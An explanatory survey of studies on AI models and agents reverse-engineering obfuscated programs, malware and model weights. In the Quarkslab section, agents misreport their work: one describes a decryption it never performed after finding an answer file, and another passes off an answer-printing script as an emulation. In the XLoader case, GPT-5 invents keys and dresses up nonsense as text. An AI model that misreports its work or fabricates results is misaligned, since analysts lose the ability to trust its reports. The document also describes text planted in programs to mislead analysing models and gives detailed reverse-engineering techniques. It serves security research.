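Opaque predicates can easily lead to the more serious kind of mistake. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi, May 2025) examined commercial language models using a four-dimensional framework for assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions. Feng and Saha (2025), in *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, report that it found systematic weaknesses in the models, including misreading predicates and having trouble combining information from different parts of the code. In the earlier licence check, a model that misread "*x* × (*x* + 1) is even" might delete the real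 formula and keep the decoy. The resulting code would look clean but accept 115 instead of 7.

Feng and Saha's experiments show that readability is a poor guide to correctness. On programs with disguised arithmetic, the small model Ministral-8B averaged 61 out of 100 for readability, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 57. But only 27% of Ministral-8B's programs compiled, compared with 97% of GPT-4.1-mini's.

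### How researchers check the output

Running the recovered code is the most direct way to find such mistakes. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models translate disguised programs into Python, then tested each translation. A failed test proves that the translation is wrong, though a translation that passes every test may still fail on other inputs.

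Other teams used weaker checks. Mohseni and colleagues compared the printed output of the original and recovered programs using BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts shared words and phrases. A program that prints nine correct numbers and one wrong one can still get a good score. Feng and Saha compared how many test cases the symbolic execution tool KLEE generated for each program. If the original licence check accepts 7 and a faulty copy accepts 8, KLEE generates two cases for each, one accepted and one rejected, so the faulty copy gets a perfect score.

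*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) deals with decompiled code, which generally can't run. Its "semantic preservation" score is

0.55 × *E* + 0.45 × *J*,

where *E* is the similarity of two functions as judged by a small language model, and *J* is the share of inputs, global variables, function calls and return values that they have in common. This is really a measure of resemblance. Obfuscated code does the same thing as the original, so it should score 100%, but it scored between 61% and 86% depending on the obfuscation. GooMBA, a plug-in that uses a solver to verify its simplifications of disguised arithmetic, lowered the score from 74% to 64%.

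The same researchers also used BLEU to compare the text of the recovered code with the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 31% when they left the names in and 48% when they removed them. The score was lower with names present because the model suggested new ones that didn't match the original, whereas without them it used standard placeholders that often did. BLEU therefore penalises the guessing that makes a language model useful to a reader.

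Their measure of readability, Halstead effort, rises with the number and variety of operations and variables, so a model can improve its score by leaving out part of the program.

### What scrambled names do to a model's reasoning

Renaming a variable makes no difference to a solver, but it can make a large difference to a language model. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, gave models Java programs with claims about their results and asked whether each claim was true. They then disguised the programs in four ways. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave these shares of correct first answers in the tests, published in September 2026:

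| Version of the program | HumanEval-X problems | CruxEval-X problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Dead code added | 70.5% | 66.1% |
| Function calls made indirect | 72.0% | 77.2% |
| Control flow flattened | 73.3% | 67.8% |
| Names scrambled | 40.2% | 74.5% |

Renaming lowered scores the most on the first set, and dead code lowered them the most on the second. HumanEval-X is based on a well-known programming test from 2021, so the model's training data may have included many of the problems, and familiar names may have helped it recall the answers. Random guessing would also score about 50% on an even mix of true and false claims, which is higher than the model's 40%, so renaming may have misled the model as well as removing clues.

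In an example from Rong and colleagues, obfuscation changed how a model reasoned about a program that calculates the number of ways to choose two items from three. When the function was called `binomialCoefficient`, the model recalled the formula and answered 3 without following the loop. After they scrambled the names, added dead code and altered the control flow, the model evaluated each condition, worked out that the first block never runs because 9 − 9 is 0, followed the loop, and again answered 3. Rong and colleagues attribute these answers to Qwen2.5-7B in one place and to GPT-4 in another.

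They also compared a sample of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers before and after renaming. The share with no reasoning fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, while the share that referred to specific statements in the code rose from 86.5% to 98.0%. Renaming had removed a shortcut, but the model could often answer correctly without it. However, the share that relied on superficial clues also rose, from 6.3% to 10.7%.

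Stronger models seem to lose much less. In the September 2026 tests by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 correctly translated 92.9% of the original programs and 90.0% of the disguised ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B did slightly better on the disguised programs (90.5%) than on the originals (88.3%), while CodeLlama-7B fell from 57.1% to 48.9%. But the disguises were fairly mild. They included scrambled names, dead branches and missing formatting, but not flattening. The problems again came from the HumanEval family.

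Wen and colleagues also asked each model to restore the code before translating it, which lowered the success rate of six of the seven models. GPT-4.1's rate fell to 86.8%. With restoration, GPT-4.1 correctly translated 69.8% of the programs it had previously translated correctly only without the disguise, but it failed on 8.4% of those it had previously translated correctly both with and without the disguise. The second group was much larger, so the losses outweighed the gains. Someone who wants to reuse a competitor's routine may therefore do better to have a model translate it without restoring it first.

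### Step-by-step instructions

Flattening and opaque predicates require a model to keep track of many blocks at once. Mohseni and colleagues tested whether detailed instructions help. They prompted the model to find the dispatcher, trace the variable that selects the next block, rebuild the order of the blocks, identify conditions that never vary, and delete code that can't run. They tested the prompt on 12 standard C programs, such as sorting algorithms, with names and comments removed.

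They scored each recovered control flow graph as

1 − edits / size of the larger graph.

This is stricter than the formula Yadegari's team used. A recovered licence check with one extra block and one extra jump scores 1 − 2/7, or 71%, where the older formula gave 83%. In April 2026 they reported these results for programs that Tigress had protected with both flattening and opaque predicates:

| Model | Graph similarity: simple prompt | Graph similarity: step by step | Output similarity: simple prompt | Output similarity: step by step |
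|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 100% | 76.8% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 51.2% | 85.8% | 61.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen-3 Max | 48.3% | 82.1% | 53.6% | 87.3% |
| QwQ-32B | failed | 70.6% | failed | 79.1% |
| o3 | 21.8% | 70.6% | failed | 69.0% |

The gains are large, but the instructions may not account for all of them. Showing a model typical opaque predicates, with an explanation of why each is always true or always false, also improved the results. Many obfuscators reuse a small set of patterns, so these examples would help less against one that uses different patterns. A model can also recognise a textbook sorting algorithm without its name, but not a company's secret formula.

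Adding more opaque predicates still made the task harder. On three more complex programs, GPT-5's output score barely changed with up to 20 added predicates but fell below 80% at 40. QwQ-32B failed beyond 10, and o3 could remove only a few.

### Decompiled code and malware

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, published in April 2026, tested whether models could restore obfuscated programs from decompiled code. The test used 2,092 short C and C++ programs and all 63 combinations of six obfuscations.

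On flattened code, D810, a plug-in that applies fixed rules, did much better than the models. Its output was 83% similar to the original text, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-R1, 37% for o1 and 27% for GPT-4o, which was no closer than the flattened code itself. But D810 recognises only certain disguises, and the team found that it couldn't process combined ones.

ChatDEOB, a small model with extra training on deobfuscation, did best on single obfuscations, with an average resemblance score of 78.2%. When the researchers applied all six obfuscations at once, its score fell to 58.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9%. They conclude that reasoning ability matters more than specialised training when obfuscations are combined. They may be right, but a gap of less than five points on this score is weak evidence.

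The team also tested 500 functions from backdoors, botnets and other malware. DeepSeek-R1 cut Halstead effort by about 60%, but had trouble preserving the meaning of heavily disguised arithmetic. ChatDEOB had the highest resemblance score. Both exact tools, D810 and GooMBA, performed poorly on unfamiliar disguises. The team had recompiled the samples with its own obfuscation, so the test is less realistic than one on malware as criminals distribute it.

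Mohseni and colleagues point out that malware analysts often need to know only what a program does and how dangerous it is, and imperfect code can still be useful for that.

### Combining language models with exact tools

Giving the model facts that an exact tool has already established can reduce mistakes. Feng and Saha trained three models on pairs of disguised and original programs, with and without output from KLEE. For the licence check, that output would include the condition (*x* XOR 90) + 7 = 100 and a test input of 7.

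In these November 2025 tests, adding KLEE's output raised GPT-4.1-mini's test-count score by 6 to 9 points on each of four obfuscations. The share of its flattened programs that compiled also rose, from 76% to 88%. The benefit was less consistent than Feng and Saha's summary suggests, because Codestral's share fell from 94% to 85% on the same obfuscation. GPT-4.1-mini also needed the extra training to use KLEE's output. Without that training, adding the output reduced the share of its programs that compiled from 91% to 73%.

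This experiment probably overstates how much KLEE would help an attacker. Feng and Saha ran KLEE on the original programs and excluded those with too many paths. A real attacker has only the disguised program, where defences such as the loops that Ollivier and colleagues designed can stop KLEE.

Rong and colleagues use exact analysis to guide what the model concentrates on. Their tool, CodeSteer, finds the statements that both depend on the input and affect the output. It then adjusts the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the next word. In simplified form,

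new weight ∝ old weight × relevance*ᵝ*,

where *β* sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a dead block has a weight of 0.6 and the real formula 0.4, with relevance values of 0.1 and 0.9. If *β* is 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the formula now gets 86% of the attention shared between them.

CodeSteer raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the renamed HumanEval-X programs from 40.2% to 78.3%, slightly above its score on the originals. It didn't help when the disguise replaced *a* + *b* with (*a* XOR *b*) + 2(*a* AND *b*), presumably because every part of that formula is relevant. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an analyst can't use it with a model available only as an online service.

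CASCADE, which Jiang, Kovuri, Tao and Tan of Google presented in 2025, divides the work more strictly. It deobfuscates JavaScript, and Feng and Saha describe it as already in use at Google. The company's language model, Gemini, identifies the pattern behind the disguise, and exact transformations then rewrite the program. Suppose an obfuscator has hidden all of a script's text behind a function `f`, so that one line reads:

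```
console[f(3)](f(7))
```

The model's task would be to recognise that `f` decodes text. An exact tool could then work out that `f(3)` is "log" and `f(7)` is "Licence accepted", and put the results back:

```
console.log("Licence accepted")
```

The model may still pick the wrong function, but it can't change a maximum into a sum unnoticed, because it doesn't write the final code.

### Results that stronger models may overturn

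Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The points at which models fail will probably be the first results to go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 only about four months after o3, yet GPT-5 handled numbers of opaque predicates that prevented o3 from producing a working program.

Detailed guidance may also help stronger models less. GPT-5 gained less from step-by-step instructions than weaker models did, partly because it had less room to improve. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, five worked examples raised CodeLlama's resemblance score from 68.2% to 72.9%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 69.7% to 70.3%.

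Rong and colleagues suggest that existing obfuscation may remain effective against language models. But their main tests used small open models, and GPT-4.1 lost less than three percentage points on mild disguises, which already casts some doubt on this. Wen and colleagues' finding that restoration does more harm than good may not last either, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will break fewer working programs.

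None of the teams tested virtualization or packing, so the results don't show how well models handle either. The models also couldn't run the disguised program to check their answers, as an agent with a debugger can.

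## AI agents with reverse-engineering tools, 2025 and 2026

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to work on a task. If it has a decompiler and can run scripts, it can test its guesses about what disguised code does.

### How an agent takes a program apart

The model itself still only produces text. When it writes a request such as "decompile this function", the software around it runs the decompiler and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. Given the licence check, which accepts *x* if (*x* XOR 90) + 7 = 100, an agent might proceed like this:

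1. It asks for the decompiled function and gets the formula back.
2. It forms a hypothesis: the program scrambles the input and compares the result with 100, so perhaps only one number is valid.
3. It writes a script that tries all 256 values.
4. It runs the script, which prints 7.
5. It runs the program and enters 7. If the program rejects the number, the agent looks for the mistake and returns to an earlier step.

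In the 2016 survey, a human analyst decides what to try next, and an agent automates part of that job. For example, it can attempt each step of the manual attack on virtualization that Rolles described in 2009, and it can write a new tool when no existing one fits.

### Claude Opus 4.6 against Tigress

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* tested how well an AI agent can reverse-engineer obfuscated programs. In April 2026, the security company's researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model 22 versions of a small program that asks for a password. One version was unprotected, and the other 21 used different combinations of disguises from the obfuscation tool Tigress.

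The program doesn't contain the password, `r3v3rs3!`. It contains a 32-bit starting number and the eight bytes that the correct password turns into after scrambling. The program derives four keys from the starting number by repeatedly calculating

*s* → 1,103,515,245 × *s* + 12,345.

It then XORs the password with the first key, moves the first character to the end, and does the same with the other three keys. Every step is reversible, so an agent that finds the starting number, the formula and the eight bytes can calculate the password.

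Each agent had the disassembler IDA Pro and a Linux machine for its scripts, but had to solve the problem by static analysis. Another copy of Opus 4.6 supervised the agents, stopped those that seemed stuck, and graded the results. Two runs on virtualized programs hung, which left 20:

| Protection | Password found? | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | $0.43 | 2 min |
| Disguised arithmetic | yes | $0.47 | 2 min |
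| Disguised constants | yes | $1.65 | 10 min |
| Flattening | yes | $1.27 | 7 min |
| Virtualization | yes | $6.00 | 25 min |
| Code generated at run time (two versions) | no | about $6 each | 32 min; other run stopped |
| Disguised constants and arithmetic | yes | $1.08 | 6 min |
| Flattening and disguised arithmetic | yes | $1.47 | 8 min |
| Virtualization and disguised arithmetic | yes | $3.85 | 19 min |
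| Virtualization and disguised constants | no | about $5 | stopped |
| Flattening and virtualization | no | about $3 | stopped |
| Code generated at run time and disguised arithmetic | no | about $3 | stopped |
| Two nested interpreters, or at least three disguises (seven programs) | none | $2 to $6 each | 19 min; other six runs stopped |

Opus 4.6 solved seven of the 19 protected programs, each of which had one or two disguises. Elastic reports an average cost of $2.39 per success and $4.83 per failure, but the individual costs of the successes average closer to $2.

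The agent failed on every program that generates machine code while it runs, which Salwan's 2018 tool couldn't handle either. It found the code that does the scrambling, but not the constants it needed. With two nested interpreters, it recovered the outer one's instructions, then used most of its budget building an emulator for them. Salwan's tool had handled two interpreters, but only after a person had identified the input.

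The researchers then protected six of the solved programs again with Tigress's most aggressive settings, and Opus 4.6 still solved all six. The cost rose most for flattening with disguised arithmetic, from $1.47 to $6.60, and the time rose from 8 minutes to 35. According to Elastic, this is because flattening produces one enormous function, while each instruction of a Tigress interpreter stays small and easy to read. The cost of defeating virtualization alone fell slightly, to $5.07, presumably by chance, so small differences between these figures mean little.

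### Obfuscation aimed at models

In the second half of the experiment, Opus 4.6 helped write obfuscation designed to stop attacks by the same model. After each version, a fresh copy of the model attacked the program, and the researchers used its recorded reasoning to decide what to change. They looked for ways to exploit three weaknesses.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and everything an agent reads or tries uses up some of it. According to Elastic, the model also reasons worse as the window fills, so useless code hinders the agent even if the agent eventually recognises it as useless. Each step also costs money, and a service that checks thousands of files can't spend $10 on every one. Opus 4.6 also tended to look for shortcuts when a problem was hard, and might accept a plausible explanation without checking it.

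The first of the three resulting obfuscators worked mainly by using up the agent's budget. The obfuscated program performed 100,000 decryptions in sequence before the password check appeared. A computer does this in about 55 milliseconds, but the agent couldn't run the program, so it repeated the decryptions in its own slow script. The agent reached the $10 limit after 56 minutes. Elastic expects this defense to become less effective as agents gain tools for running programs.

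The second obfuscator hid the password check inside a working encryption utility. Opus 4.6 defeated the first six versions. On the seventh, it at most noticed something odd and dismissed it, even though the researchers had told it to look for hidden code. That attempt cost $5.20. Without the hint, it described the harmless utility and stopped. The researchers were sure a skilled human would see through this disguise in less than five minutes.

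The third scattered the check among 3,000 similar functions. Opus 4.6 solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, because it could find how the functions were connected with a single search for a repeated pattern. After the researchers removed that shortcut, the agent spent 46 minutes and $8.83, then gave the eight stored bytes as the password.

Text planted in a program can also mislead a model that analyses it. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) deceived two open-weight models this way on small test programs, but Elastic's attempts failed against Opus 4.6.

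### When the agent can run the code

Elastic's researchers had one week and tested one model on one password program. They list a single run for each target. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

The restriction to static analysis probably matters even more. An attacker with a debugger could enter a wrong eight-character password and read its scrambled form from memory just before the comparison. XORing that with the eight stored bytes gives every bit where the guess differs from the real password, with the two halves swapped. This works however thoroughly Tigress disguises the scrambling, as long as the attacker can find the two values in memory.

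In a series of tests in 2026, Quarkslab, a security company that develops software protections, had its agents recover hidden text from programs built for a different processor, which the agents could run in an emulator. It used Opus 4.6 for most sessions and Opus 5 for the later ones. When a program used flattening, opaque predicates and disguised arithmetic, the agents found the encrypted text and the routine that decodes it, copied the relevant steps into a script and ran them. If that looked too difficult, they ran the original code instead. Recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average.

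Quarkslab argues that obfuscation still works, because the agents never undid a protection and had to go around it. But that distinction matters little to a developer whose hidden text is recovered anyway. Professional testers had also bypassed protections in the experiments by Ceccato's team, so agents may have found the same easier method.

The agents' reports were unreliable. One agent found a file that listed the answers, returned the correct text, and described a decryption it had never performed. Another presented a script as an emulation of the program, but the script only printed the answer. That agent had in fact discovered that a disguised formula gave the same result for every input, but the script didn't show this work. One correct answer is therefore not enough evidence that an agent has built a tool that will work on the next version of a program.

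As a defence, Quarkslab proposes making the hidden text depend on details of the real device that an emulator can't reproduce, and returning a plausible wrong answer everywhere else. An agent that tends to stop at the first plausible result might never notice the error. The approach is close to the environment-based keys that Riordan and Schneier proposed in 1998. Quarkslab acknowledges that the same techniques also frustrate human analysts.

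### Agents compared with human analysts

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. Both groups could use only static analysis. The researchers describe no obfuscation in either program, although both programs use encryption. For each program they listed seven things that an analyst should discover, and gave one point for each. The October 2026 results include these averages:

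| Analyst | Program with its own network protocol | Encrypted file manager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest models took about 11 minutes per program. The ten best humans, selected partly for their speed, took 75 minutes on the first program and 47 on the second. But the programs and their source code were already public, so the models may have been trained on them.

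The strong agents read about as much of each program as the best humans did, but in a different order. On the first program, humans mostly followed calls from one function to the next, and about 86% of their views were of functions they had already seen. The agents' figure was 8% because they jumped around the program and kept what they read in the context window. This works as long as the program fits in the window. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, the decompiled code was too long for a window of a million tokens (fragments of words) for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications. Obfuscation that makes code longer would make more programs exceed that limit.

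*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) reported weaker results. It tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions, with debuggers as well as decompilers. Opus 4.7 did best, solving 62% overall, but with the same basic instructions it solved only 48% of the puzzles in the harder collection. Memorisation helped on the easier collection, where Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the answers exactly from the descriptions alone, with no program to analyse.

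To find out where agents fail, the team divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to submitting the answer. On the harder puzzles, successful and unsuccessful runs looked similar until the agent had to recognise the program's main algorithm, which it did in 76% of the successful runs and 46% of the unsuccessful ones. Successful agents then wrote a script, while unsuccessful ones tended to reread the same code. A larger budget or encouragement to continue rarely helped. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle turned 14% of Opus 4.7's failures into successes, and the other changes did the same for 10% to 15%.

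Elastic's researchers suggested that Opus 4.6 might solve the harder Tigress programs with more money and some guidance. Benkraouda and colleagues believe agents lack the necessary understanding. Both may be right about different programs. One agent understood the chain of 100,000 decryptions but failed because it couldn't run it fast enough, whereas a model that can't recognise an algorithm gains little from rereading it. A $2 increase is also a weak test of what a much larger budget would do.

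In their April 2026 review of earlier research, *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, Radey, West and Fawaz concluded that obfuscation remains a hurdle for agents. They cite an evaluation of LLM4Decompile, a 2024 family of models trained to decompile code, in which flattening reduced the success rate by more than 70%. This is weak evidence about the strongest agents of 2026, since Opus 4.6 got through default flattening for $1.27, though its task was easier in one respect because it had to find a password rather than restore the whole program. Elastic's results support the review's conclusion for programs that combine several disguises. Radey and colleagues also expect programs to impose strict time limits, which would hinder agents because models are slow to decide on each step.

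Results seem to depend on both the model and the task. In the comparison with humans, different models scored from 0 to 6.8 on the same program. In Elastic's test, the same model found the same password easily or not at all, depending on the disguise. Doria and colleagues found agents equal to the best humans, while Benkraouda and colleagues saw them fail on half of the harder puzzles. The two studies have no model or program in common, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from newer models and how much from easier tasks.

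Large programs can be hard for agents to analyze even without obfuscation. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, by Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, describes a February 2026 test in which agents searched large compiled programs for backdoors. Opus 4.6 did best, with a pass rate of 49%.

### XLoader, a heavily protected target

Bukhteyev (2025), in *Beating XLoader at Speed*, describes how the security company Check Point used GPT-5 to analyze version 8.0 of XLoader, an information-stealing malware program. XLoader is heavily obfuscated. It decrypts important code just before using it and encrypts it again soon afterwards, with different keys for different layers. It also disguises its calls to the operating system, checks for signs of an analyst's tools, and hides the addresses of its control servers among dozens of decoys. Its developers change the protection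 so often that an extraction tool may stop working with the next version.

Bukhteyev exported everything IDA Pro could recover and uploaded it to ChatGPT with the malware file. GPT-5 could then write scripts and run them on the file in its own sandbox. He connected the model to a debugger to obtain keys that existed only while the malware was running. He first asked for a general analysis from the program's entry point. After 8 minutes and 46 seconds, GPT-5 correctly reported that the program was packed, identified the cipher RC4, and suggested that the sample resembled XLoader.

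GPT-5 also made mistakes. It sometimes invented missing keys. When a decryption produced nonsense, it re-encoded the result as ordinary letters and digits to make it look like text. Bukhteyev added rules requiring the model to quote the line of code behind every number and to report missing data instead of making it up.

TechRadar's *One of the most devious malware strains might have been cracked* reports that the work uncovered 64 hidden control domains, and adds that AI doesn't replace human analysts. Bukhteyev claims that researchers can now do in hours what used to take days. But a person prepared the data, supplied the debugger and caught what GPT-5 made up, so the case is better evidence that AI can be a fast assistant than that it can work alone. The case also involves layered encryption, so it shows little about how GPT-5 would handle commercial virtualization.

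### Rebuilding TinyTurla-NG, Slack and Finder

In November 2026, the security company Intezer had agents write new source code for three existing programs: a sample of the TinyTurla-NG backdoor, the office messaging program Slack, and Finder, Apple's file manager. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* says that Slack's code was minified, which means a tool had shortened it by removing spacing and descriptive names. It describes the other two only as compiled programs and mentions no obfuscation in any of the three. Slack's missing names would hinder a human reader, but none of these cases shows that agents can undo flattening or virtualization.

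TinyTurla-NG is the best-documented case. GPT-5.6 Sol directed the work, with help from Kimi K3, and the agents produced about 3,100 lines of code. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. Intezer's researchers stress that this figure describes the programs' structure. They checked behaviour separately by comparing readable translations of each original function and its replacement.

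Slack's client contains more than 500,000 functions, mostly from third-party libraries, which Claude helped to identify. Slack doesn't offer its server for download, so the agents built a substitute from the company's documentation and observed network traffic. The result worked well enough for the researchers to add autocomplete. The rebuilt Finder still lacked some functions that depend on online files and other parts of macOS. Intezer published neither the cost nor the time for any of the three, so a company can't tell how much it would cost a competitor to do the same.

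In late October 2026, The Conversation reported that one engineer had used AI tools to make what were essentially free versions of Microsoft Office and Adobe programs, and that some software produced this way already had strange bugs. Intezer advises companies to obfuscate and encrypt their programs, which its researchers believe makes reverse engineering harder for agents. Elastic's results support this advice for programs that combine several disguises, but much less for programs that only disguise their arithmetic.

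### Hosted models and downloadable ones

Check Point used the ordinary ChatGPT website, and Elastic's researchers paid for access to Claude. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to help reverse-engineer a program, or it can close the customer's account. These restrictions are hard to apply only to misuse, because a malware analyst and a software pirate may both ask a model to find a key and decrypt the code.

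Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the provider has no such control over those copies. In April 2026, Elastic's researchers wrote that the strongest models they used were not open-weight. By October, the open-weight Kimi K3 had matched GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 4.8 on the two programs in the human comparison. Kimi K3 still needs data-centre hardware, and Doria and colleagues used it through a hosting company, which could also impose rules.

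Smaller models are much weaker, but better-prepared input can make up some of the difference. Gemma 4 31B, which runs on a single graphics processor, averaged 3.2 out of 7 on the first program when it had to request code piece by piece. When the researchers gave it all the code decompiled by IDA Pro at once, its average rose to 6.8, slightly above that of the ten best humans. The model didn't reach their level on the second program.

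## Obfuscating the weights of AI models

Some developers give away their models' weights, but others want to put a model on customers' devices while keeping its weights secret. *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that developing a language model may cost millions of dollars, and that phone owners can often bypass the restrictions that stop them from reading an app's memory.

A model thief needs a copy that gives the same answers, and he can use it without knowing what any of the weights do. Someone looking for a key or an algorithm in a program, by contrast, has to find or understand a particular part of it.

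### Changing every number and no answer

A neural network passes its input through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results. A very small network with two layers calculates

*y* = *W*₂ · relu(*W*₁ · *x*),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights and relu replaces every negative number with 0. Suppose the network has two inputs, two hidden units (the numbers between the layers) and these weights:

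```
W1 =   1    2         W2 =   4    5
       3   -1
```

For the input (2, 1), the hidden units are 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Neither is negative, so relu leaves them unchanged, and the output is 4 × 4 + 5 × 5 = 41.

To disguise the network, swap the two hidden units. Then multiply the weights leading into the new first unit by 2 and those leading into the second by 10, and divide the weights leading out of them by the same factors:

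```
W1 =   6   -2         W2 =  2.5  0.4
      10   20
```

The hidden units are now 10 and 40, and the output is 2.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 40, which is 41 again. All six stored numbers have changed, but the output stays the same for every input. This works because relu(*cz*) = *c* · relu(*z*) when *c* is positive. A negative factor would turn 4 into a negative number, which relu would replace with 0.

For a network of any size, let *P* be a table that reorders the hidden units and *D* one that multiplies each by its own positive factor. The disguised weights are

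*W*₁′ = *D* *P* *W*₁ and *W*₂′ = *W*₂ *P*⁻¹ *D*⁻¹,

and the two changes cancel out.

A layer with 768 hidden units has 768! possible orders, a number with nearly 1,900 digits, and each order allows endless choices of scale. This doesn't slow down a thief, who can copy the disguised file and run it. Reordering and rescaling could even help him by scrambling an identifier that the owner had hidden in particular weights.

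A disguise protects a model only if the stolen file lacks something the model needs to run correctly. A thief who combines the disguised first layer with the original second layer, without knowing the order or the factors, gets 4 × 10 + 5 × 40 = 240 instead of 41. The owner therefore has to keep the order and the factors somewhere the thief can't reach. White-box cryptography is meant to hide such a secret inside the program itself, but attackers have broken all its published designs for AES.

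### Models inside apps

Many app developers haven't tried to hide their models. *Mind Your Weight(s)* examined 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app stores in 2020. Of the apps that ran models on the phone, 41% left them unprotected. Some of the others used the same encrypted model, so anyone who decrypted it in one app had the model from all of them.

More recently, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried in *THEMIS* to extract models from Android apps, alter them and put them back. They succeeded with 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%), including apps that recognise skin cancer and banknotes. The models were in Google's TFLite format, which is read-only partly to prevent such changes. But Google publishes a description of the format, which they used to rebuild a writable copy of each model.

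Encryption did hinder the older method of copying decrypted models from memory, which failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a pilot study. Some copies lacked the description of the model's inputs and outputs, a problem the team solved by also recording the data that the app exchanged with the model. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption routine, and the team's tool copied an area of memory that the app had never filled.

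Huang and Zhang's team built a tool to help app shops add watermarks. It changes a few weights so that a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a photo, produces an answer chosen in advance. The owner can then test a suspicious app by showing it the trigger. Reordering and rescaling the hidden units wouldn't remove this watermark, because these changes leave every answer the same, including the answer to the trigger. But a watermark can only help to prove a theft after it has happened.

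Large companies also ship readable weights. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) analysed 1,137 artifacts on six Apple platforms in Core ML, Apple's system for running models on its devices. The weights were unencrypted, and nothing checked the models for tampering before they ran. This may be deliberate, since a model that only works out which word a user is typing may not be worth hiding. The 2020, 2025 and 2026 figures measure different things, so they don't show whether protection has improved.

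### Disguising the model file

Researchers have adapted several code obfuscation methods to AI models. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) hides what an ordinary model file reveals about each layer, such as its type, settings and connections, and leaves the weights out of the file. It also adds extra layers and shortcuts, much as other obfuscators add irrelevant code. These changes make it hard for an attacker to find a similar model on the web by comparing structures, which could help him plan an attack on the disguised one. The app must still have the weights somewhere, because it can't run the model without them.

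The following year, *DynaMO* (2024) showed that attackers could still extract information from models disguised this way by monitoring the app while it ran. The 2016 survey had found the same weakness in most ways of hiding data in programs. DynaMO couples the disguised operations so that an attacker who looks at only one doesn't see the original calculation. The two-layer example is similar because the first layer's output is meaningful only as input to the matching second layer. In its developers' tests, DynaMO resisted existing tools and their own monitoring attack without making the model less accurate. But anyone who copies all the coupled operations still has a working model.

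Some developers compile a network into machine code, which leaves no model file. The result looks like any other program, so a thief who wants to retrain the network or move it to a different processor must first recover its structure. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes BTD, a decompiler that can do this. BTD first uses machine learning to identify each operation, such as a multiplication by a table of weights. It then runs the program to see how the operations connect, and uses symbolic execution to help work out the size of each layer and its weights. The recovered networks are identical or nearly identical to the originals.

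*NeuroDeX* (2025) tested a newer decompiler on 96 compiled programs, made from 12 common networks. The decompiler recovered nearly identical models from the 88 programs whose weights the developers hadn't rounded to save space. It identified 99.2% of operations in programs from one compiler and 97.6% in those from another. These results show that compiling a model is not enough to keep its weights secret, but they provide little evidence about deliberately obfuscated models, because the compilers were designed to make the networks fast rather than to hide them.

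Stealing a model can also be the first step of another attack. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of models on mobile devices, gives the example of an app that recognises traffic signs. An attacker could extract the model, make it misread any sign with a certain sticker on it, and put it back into the app. The survey covers obfuscation, trusted hardware, watermarks and methods that check whether a user may run the model. It finds that all existing defences are partial, and that many of the attacks assume unusually favourable conditions for the attacker.

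### Keeping the secret in trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, is a region of a processor that keeps its contents secret from the machine's owner. If the whole model ran inside one, a thief would see only its answers. But these regions have little memory and usually can't use the graphics processor, which does the heavy arithmetic in most AI systems. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, entirely inside SGX. The model took 23.3 seconds to process one input, compared with 4.3 seconds when the graphics processor did the multiplications with undisguised weights.

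Many designs therefore split the work. For each layer:

1. The trusted environment disguises the table of weights, *W*, and gives the disguised version, *W*′, to the graphics processor.
2. It sends the layer's input, *X*, hidden by random numbers.
3. The graphics processor does the large multiplication and returns the result.
4. The trusted environment undoes both disguises and performs small operations such as relu.

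The file on the graphics processor is now useless by itself, because the order and the factors never leave the trusted environment. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an image classifier was normally right 92.8% of the time. A thief who briefly trained its reordered weights without first undoing the disguise got a classifier that was right 5.4% of the time.

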